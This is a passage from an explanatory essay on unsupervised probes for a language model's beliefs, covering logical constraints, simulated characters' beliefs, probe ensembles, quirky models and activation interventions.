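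Paraphrasing also removes the wrong distractions. It should help against features of wording, such as punctuation or tense, but these did little harm in the mathematics test. A professor's opinion stays the same however the researchers reword the problem, and they could vary it between paraphrases only if they already knew it was a distraction.

Adding more laws of probability can rule out more features that are not credences. For example, a person who is certain of two statements must also be certain of both together. Suppose a probe tracks random words, and coin tosses assign "Banana" to "Paris is in France" and to "Oslo is in Norway" but "Shed" to the sentence that joins them with "and". If the probe gives "Banana" a probability of 1 and "Shed" a probability of 0, it breaks this law. Farquhar and colleagues also expect that more constraints could exclude the most trivial distractions.

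They don't expect constraints to exclude the beliefs of simulated characters. The laws of probability require beliefs to fit together, but not to be true. For any way the world could be, assigning a credence of 1 to every statement that would be true in that world and 0 to the rest satisfies every law. There are $2^n$ such assignments for $n$ logically independent statements, and adding laws about "and" and "or" determines the credences for compound statements without favouring any of these assignments. A model that represents what a consistent flat-earther believes would therefore contain a second set of credences that passes the same tests as its own.

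A constraint that goes beyond logic could help in practice. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that their method, which searches for labels that a model can predict from one another, is competitive with human labels on common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. But a character's opinions can also be easy to predict from one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* used bootstrapped prompting as a substitute for this method because it takes less compute and has similar accuracy. Bootstrapped prompting is the method that marked all liberal answers as correct.

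### Ensembles and short lists of candidates

If the most prominent feature is the wrong one, a combination of many probes might still contain the right one. One version in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* adds probes one at a time. To keep them from cancelling each other out, it reverses the sign of any probe that disagrees with the current combination on more than half of the training examples. But random probes mostly agree or disagree about whatever is most prominent, so aligning their signs is likely to strengthen that feature. Rescaling the probes to have equal influence lowered accuracy on the professor test. Averages of principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR but failed on Civil Comments, so researchers can't rely on them without labels to check the result.

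Burns accepts that several features may behave like beliefs but expects them to be few enough to check one by one. The COPA result supports this view, because the better direction was second on the list and could be identified with a modest number of labels. Farquhar and colleagues reply that language models can represent a great many features, and that predicting internet text requires a model to track what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

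The number of candidate features matters less than whether anyone can tell them apart. Suppose a model represents both its own beliefs and those of a leading physicist, and the two agree on every question that people can answer but differ on open questions in physics. Both would get the same score against reference labels, so the labels could not distinguish even these two candidates. Researchers want a method without labels for the open questions, where the two differ.

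Models that give wrong answers when Bob's name appears show how hard it is to design a decisive test. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* found that simple probes could still recover the correct answer in these cases, which is strong evidence that the activations contain more than the model's next output. But Alice always gives the correct answer in these models, so a probe that reads what Alice would say gets the same score as one that reads what the model believes. Separating the two requires a model in which neither character is always right, and an independent reason to think the model knows better than both.

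### What interventions could add

These tests only read the activations. Researchers can also change the activations, for instance by moving the one for "Paris is in France" along the probe's direction until the probe classifies the statement as false. If the rest of the network uses that direction as its belief, the model should then behave as if Paris were somewhere else. It should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is in France, and change its answers to related questions, such as which currency a visitor to Paris needs. If nothing changes, the probe has read a feature that later layers don't use.

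Interventions could also help to separate a model's belief from a character's. Changing a direction that represents Alice's opinion should affect what the model predicts Alice will say, but not what it predicts Bob will say or what it answers when the prompt mentions neither. Changing the model's own belief should affect its predictions for every character who is supposed to know the facts. This test follows from the definitions, but no study appears to have tried it on consistency-trained probes. It would not settle every case, because a model might rely on what it represents a typical well-informed writer as believing whenever it needs a belief. If no other view guides the model's behaviour, it is unclear whether a probe that finds the writer's view has failed to find the model's belief.

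There is also a technical obstacle. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates true from false inputs from the direction along which an activation has to move to change its truth value. Suppose that truth, $T$, adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations and another feature, $F$, adds $(1, 1)$:

$$h = T\,(1,0) + F\,(1,1)$$

The best probe direction is $(1,-1)$, because its dot product with $h$ is $T$, whatever the value of $F$. But moving the activation by $(1,-1)$ adds 2 to $T$ and subtracts 1 from $F$. Intervening along the direction of a perfectly accurate probe would therefore change both features, and researchers could mistake the effect of $F$ for the effect of a belief. The right direction for the intervention is $(1,0)$. Schouten and Bloem had hoped to find the two directions separately, but both versions of their eigenvalue method give the same answer for each.
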